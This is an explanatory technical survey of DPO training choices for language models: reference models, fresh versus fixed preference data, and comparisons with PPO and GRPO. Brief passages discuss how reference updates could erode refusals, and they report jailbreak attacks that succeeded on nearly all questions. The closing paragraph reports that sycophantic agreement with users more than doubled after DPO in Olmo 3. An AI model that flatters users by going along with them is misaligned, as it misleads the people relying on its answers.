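With clean labels, the ordinary updates kept helping, so repeated replacement isn't harmful in itself. With 70% of the labels flipped, most of the training signal was wrong and each round made the model worse, as the formula predicts. The drop in round 3 with 10% flipped is less certain, because a win rate measured on 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On UltraFeedback prompts, however, the win rate fell more, from 57.4% to 51.1%.

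The merged reference did better even without label noise, so it must do more than cancel label errors. It may help partly because it still contains some of the starting model's weights. No run in the study kept the reference frozen while the data changed, so the decline could also come from continued training on noisy labels.

In *ADPO*, Wang (2025) compared fixed and moving references directly, but with small networks that ranked four options. The moving reference scored 5% to 11% higher in three of four noisy settings. When the test data differed from the training data, the fixed reference scored slightly higher, 0.706 to 0.698. In a test on two simulated robots, where a student network learned from a teacher, a fixed reference did best on one robot and a moving reference did best on the other.

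These scores are weak evidence about the policies. Wang's measure is the probability of the best option after dividing out the reference's probabilities, so the same policy can get different scores when the reference changes. The paper's headline gains of 12% to 93% over "standard DPO" are also easy to misread, because that baseline has no reference.

### Doing without a reference

Removing the reference from DPO's loss leaves

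loss = −log σ( β × policy margin )

Dropping the reference is equivalent in theory to using one that gives every possible response the same probability. Liu and colleagues prove that the matching reinforcement-learning objective rewards high entropy, or spread-out probabilities, instead of closeness to the starting model. Its optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)/β), which has no separate term for whether y is fluent text, so any fluency has to come from the reward or remain from the initial weights.

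They compared this loss with DPO on Mistral-7B, using the best β for each. A third loss used the SFT model's probability for the response without its prompt as the reference:

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2 | Ranking accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 7.6% | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 16.3% | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference | 12.8% | 69.7% | 745 |
| Reference without the prompt | 13.6% | 60.2% | 389 |

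The model trained without a reference ranked the most pairs correctly, but its answers were worse than DPO's and about twice as long. One reason is that it gave more extreme probabilities to the token that ends a response, but was worse at distinguishing the endings of good answers from those of bad ones.

Successful reference-free methods stabilise training in other ways. ORPO keeps an SFT term, and SimPO averages log-probabilities over response length. SimPO beat DPO on all four models in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, so a reference isn't essential to good results. Dropping it also avoids outdated reference margins when new data arrive. But the loss then doesn't include the starting model, so only the learning rate, the length of the run and the choice of data limit how far the policy moves.

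### What remains of the starting model

The options differ in what still connects the policy to the model it came from:

| Choice | Remaining connection to the starting model | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference | Training measures every pair from it | The signal fades on pairs still in the wrong order |
| Hard updates | Direct in the first round, then only through later policies | Mistakes become part of the new baseline |
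| Soft updates with a large α | Little beyond the initial weights | Updates that never ease off, and unstable training |
| Clipped margins | Only pairs that the reference ranks correctly | Stronger learning from wrong labels and from length |
| Another model as reference | The initial weights | A poor match, or unwanted habits from the other model |
| No reference | The initial weights, plus any SFT term | Long or degenerate text without another stabiliser |

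Keeping the original reference matters most for behaviour that the new preference data don't cover, such as refusing dangerous requests. Suppose a starting model refuses a certain kind of request 99% of the time, and the learned reward mistakenly favours answering by 0.2. If each round's trained model becomes the next round's reference, ideal training at β = 0.1 would reduce refusals to 93% after one round, 64% after two and 20% after three. With the original reference kept throughout, the same error would reduce refusals only to 93%.

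A frozen reference doesn't guarantee that training has the intended effect either. Razin and colleagues used ordinary DPO to train models to refuse, but the models became less likely to do so because the loss doesn't control responses outside the preference data.

There is little direct evidence on how updating the reference affects safety. Gorbatovski and colleagues attacked their Llama models with two automated methods for getting round refusals. One succeeded every time, and the other's best single attack template worked on 94% to 99% of questions, whether or not the reference had been updated. The models were so vulnerable that the test could hardly have detected a loss of safety. Updates did improve harmlessness scores on the 150 provocative prompts, but those models had been trained on preferences about harmlessness, so the result may not carry over to data that are only about helpfulness.

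A trainer who changes or drops the reference can still keep the starting model for measurement. Before each replacement, the trainer can estimate the policy's KL divergence from the starting model on fresh samples and repeat the same refusal tests. A trainer who compares the policy only with the latest reference could miss a gradual decline in refusals, because each new reference may already refuse slightly less often than the one before.

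## What is lost by avoiding reinforcement learning and fresh data?

Replacing PPO with DPO usually changes both the loss and the data, which go from fresh responses to fixed pairs. A developer can make the two choices separately:

| | Fixed responses | Fresh responses from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct preference loss** | Ordinary DPO, IPO and KTO | Online or iterative DPO |
| **Reinforcement-learning loss** | Offline PPO, as in the KTO experiments | PPO and GRPO |

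Ordinary DPO's disadvantage seems to come mostly from its fixed data. The evidence that the loss function itself matters is weaker, though PPO did much better than iterative DPO in one study of programming.

### Why fixed pairs lose value

A preference pair is most useful when it concerns something the policy might write. Suppose a model omits the main point in 30% of its summaries and invents a fact in 2%. A thousand sampled summaries would include about 20 with an invented fact, so preference pairs built from them mostly teach the model to include the main point. After training, the model rarely omits the main point, but its summaries are longer and 12% contain an invented fact. A thousand new samples would include about 120 such summaries, while the old pairs still include only about 20 and mostly correct a mistake the model now rarely makes.

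Fixed pairs also can't show when the policy has moved to responses that nobody has judged. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses. The reference gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never produces the third. The data contains only one comparison, in which the judge preferred the first response to the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability, even if the policy gives the first 10% and the third 90%. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out. Fresh sampling would also expose the problem, since nine out of ten samples would be the third response and a judge could mark it down.

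More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that the policies PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the preference data are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

### On-policy DPO step by step

On-policy DPO keeps the loss and replaces the data as training proceeds:

1. **Sample.** The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. **Judge.** A reward model, another language model or an automatic check scores them.
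3. **Pair.** The trainer usually takes the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. If answers are simply right or wrong, it can pick one of each at random.
4. **Train.** The policy takes one or more steps on the DPO loss.
5. **Repeat.** The updated policy writes the next responses.

The number of training steps between refreshes determines how fresh the data are. Fully online DPO samples new responses after every step, while iterative DPO typically does so after a whole pass over the data. The reference can stay frozen or be updated along with the policy.

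This procedure loses some of DPO's simplicity because it needs text generation during training and a judge that can score new responses. It also provides no training signal on prompts where the responses are all right or all wrong. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight of eight attempts will be correct 43% of the time. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, all eight will be wrong 92% of the time, so very hard problems yield few pairs.

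### The same loss with fresher data

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, changed how often the model that generates responses was updated. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on chat, where a reward model scored them. Even the offline pairs came from the starting model, so the comparison is about how old the responses were and not about which model family wrote them. AlpacaEval 2 scores include the correction for length:

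| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| DPO, generator updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

Fresh responses improved DPO on all three tests, most of all on chat. On mathematics, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, and scored 58.9% on MATH-500. Training with the same interval was too unstable on chat, where 32 steps used up all 1,000 prompts.

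Fresh data may not account for the whole gain. Some of the runs updated the reference model along with the generator, and updating the reference can raise scores even when the preference pairs stay the same.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested when fresh data matters, using artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on the length of a response. Fresher samples led to faster learning and better results when the goal was to write as little as possible, which the starting model rarely did. They made little difference when the goal was a length that the starting model already tended to produce.

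On the tasks where good responses were initially rare, on-policy DPO beat both offline DPO and PPO. The advantage didn't depend on new human labels, because the reward model that scored the new responses was trained on the same preferences that offline DPO used. A reward model can generalise from old comparisons to responses generated later.

Xu and colleagues found that fresh data also made answers safer, but less helpful. They trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons labelled for both safety and helpfulness. After fine-tuning on safe responses, ordinary DPO produced safe answers 71.8% of the time. Iterative DPO reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, about the same as PPO's 99.6%. But its helpfulness score was −3.27 after the second round, compared with −1.62 for ordinary DPO and 4.47 for PPO.

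### Fresh data with different losses

With fresh data, DPO and GRPO can make nearly the same update. GRPO gives each response an advantage, which in the version used by Lanchantin and colleagues is its reward minus the group's average. If one answer is correct (reward 1) and another is wrong (reward 0), the average is ½ and the advantages are +½ and −½. Without a KL penalty, the policy moves in the direction

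½ · [ ∇ log π(correct) − ∇ log π(wrong) ]

DPO's step on the same pair is the same bracketed term multiplied by β and the gradient weight. If the reference is a copy of the current policy, that weight is also ½. The two steps then differ only by the factor β, which a different learning rate can offset.

GRPO and DPO differ when groups are larger. If a share p of N responses is correct, GRPO's total push is N · p · (1 − p) times the gap between the average gradients of the correct and wrong answers. With eight responses, this factor is 2 when half are correct and 0.88 when only one is. GRPO therefore concentrates on problems that the model solves about half the time, while DPO with one random pair per problem gives both cases equal weight.

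In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, this difference did not consistently favour online DPO or GRPO. The two were level on mathematics, while online DPO led by eight points on AlpacaEval 2 and GRPO led by four on Arena-Hard. Averaging the DPO loss over every pair of correct and wrong answers, or combining it with the GRPO loss, made no substantial difference on mathematics.

Xu and colleagues saw a much larger gap on programming. They trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS, a set of coding problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of five programs passed its tests:

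| Training | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

On CodeContests, a harder set, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems and SFT 15.2%. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%, and ordinary DPO solved none because it wrote meaningless code.

Such a collapse looks more like failed training than DPO's normal performance. The APPS comparison may also have given DPO less fresh data than PPO, since the programs in DPO's preference pairs came from the base model. The gap was smaller in dialogue, where the DPO runs worked properly. In GPT-4's evaluations, PPO beat ordinary DPO by 42% to 30% and iterative DPO by 36% to 28%, with the rest ties.

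### Comparisons that change both at once

Many tests compare offline DPO with a reinforcement-learning method that samples responses as it trains. They show which complete procedure works better but can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 on five preference datasets, using each dataset both for DPO and to train the reward model for PPO. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across six categories of tests. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher on safety, but almost all of that gain came from one dataset of Chatbot Arena votes. Training on that dataset gave a safety score of 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO.

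The dataset mattered much more than the method. DPO's overall average ranged from 54.7 with the Chatbot Arena data to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. PPO raised the UltraFeedback result to 62.2.

Li found a larger gap in the same 2026 study that compared 20 preference losses. A GRPO-type method, SGRPO, reached 58.0% on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 8.9 points above DPO, but SFT on the dataset's own solutions came within 3.6 points of SGRPO. On MATH, SGRPO and DPO differed by only 0.08 points, or four problems out of 5,000. All the models had trained on GSM8K problems, and Li suspects that much of the GSM8K gap reflects how well they learned the required answer format.

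Reinforcement learning did not always beat DPO, even on GSM8K. At 0.5 billion parameters, SGRPO scored 32.5% and DPO scored 34.0%. At 1.5 billion, two other GRPO variants scored 39.6% and 5.2%, compared with 49.1% for DPO. Li did not run reinforcement learning on the larger models.

#### Reward gained for a given KL divergence

Another way to compare methods is to ask how much reward each one gains for a given movement away from the starting model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the most that any method could gain. For the best policy π*, the increase in average reward is

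gain = β · [ KL( π* ‖ π_ref ) + KL( π_ref ‖ π* ) ]

This follows from the formula behind DPO, log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z. Averaging both sides over responses from π*, then over responses from π_ref, and subtracting the second result from the first removes log Z. In the earlier example of three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the best policy at β = 1 gains 0.65 in reward with a KL divergence of 0.32, and no policy within that divergence can gain more.

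The researchers estimated this limit for Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and for safety with the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr. PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of it at every divergence tested, despite an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-N came close, but needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt at the highest divergences. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples therefore does not guarantee that a policy will come close to the limit for its KL divergence.

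The test favours the methods that use a reward model, because the same reward model scored the results. PPO and GRPO trained on its scores and best-of-N used them to select responses, while DPO trained only on preference pairs.

### What fresh data cost

In Li's runs, SGRPO took about six times as long as SFT at 1.5 billion parameters. At 0.5 billion, it used 46 times as much compute as the offline methods and brought no benefit over DPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 high-end GPUs for training and at least eight more to generate responses. Updating the generator less often reduces the wait for responses, because it can produce many in parallel while training continues.

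Training can be unstable in both families. Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO cut the share of introductory APPS problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalised advantages, much larger batches and a slowly moving reference raised the share to 44.4%. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly. They reduced the problem by raising Adam's epsilon, a small constant that keeps the optimiser from turning tiny gradients into full-sized steps. Online DPO on mathematics could also collapse into very short answers if the reference stayed frozen.

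Fresh responses also need a reliable judge. A program can check a mathematical answer, but most chat requests have no single correct response, so training depends on a reward model or another language model. The summarisation experiment by Ziegler and colleagues suggested that the judge may become outdated because it was trained on older responses.

In the chat runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, the online DPO model that scored 83.1% on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on MATH-500. Its answers also grew longer, which the researchers attribute to the reward model giving longer answers higher scores. A model trained on both chat and mathematics avoided the loss, scoring 57.3% on MATH-500. It also scored 57.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.4% for the chat-only model, although it trained on far more prompts.

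Fixed data can also teach a policy things it would rarely discover by itself. If the policy almost never solves a certain kind of problem, sampling from it yields few or no correct answers to learn from, but a stronger model can supply them.

### Where released models still use DPO

Several developers who publish their training recipes use DPO followed by reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI trains its open model families Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). The institute's own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives this order for both the reasoning version and the ordinary assistant. It also describes a separate experiment, RL-Zero, that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

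Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, lists other recent examples:

- **SmolLM3** (July 2025) had a DPO stage on reasoning traces after SFT.
- **LFM2** (November 2025), from Liquid AI, used length-normalised DPO on partly refreshed data, followed by reinforcement learning with checked rewards.
- **Nemotron 3** (December 2025), from Nvidia, combined DPO with binary classifier optimisation, the alternative to KTO, in one offline stage. A reward model that writes out its judgements scored the data.

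Lambert thinks DPO works especially well in recipes that draw on many teacher models. In Olmo 3, for example, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response for 125,000 of the preference pairs. The larger model's answer was assumed to be better, so nobody had to judge these pairs individually. Delta learning is the idea that the gap in quality between two responses matters more than which models wrote them. Tülu 3 also included some responses from the model being trained, which Lambert says helps DPO adjust the words the model is likely to use.

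Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can produce better ones. This is an informed opinion, but published recipes can't confirm it for laboratories that keep theirs private.

Later reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily undo the side effects of a DPO stage. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with a user to please them, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. The rate was lower when the DPO stage used only pairs judged by a GPT model than when it used only the delta-learning pairs.
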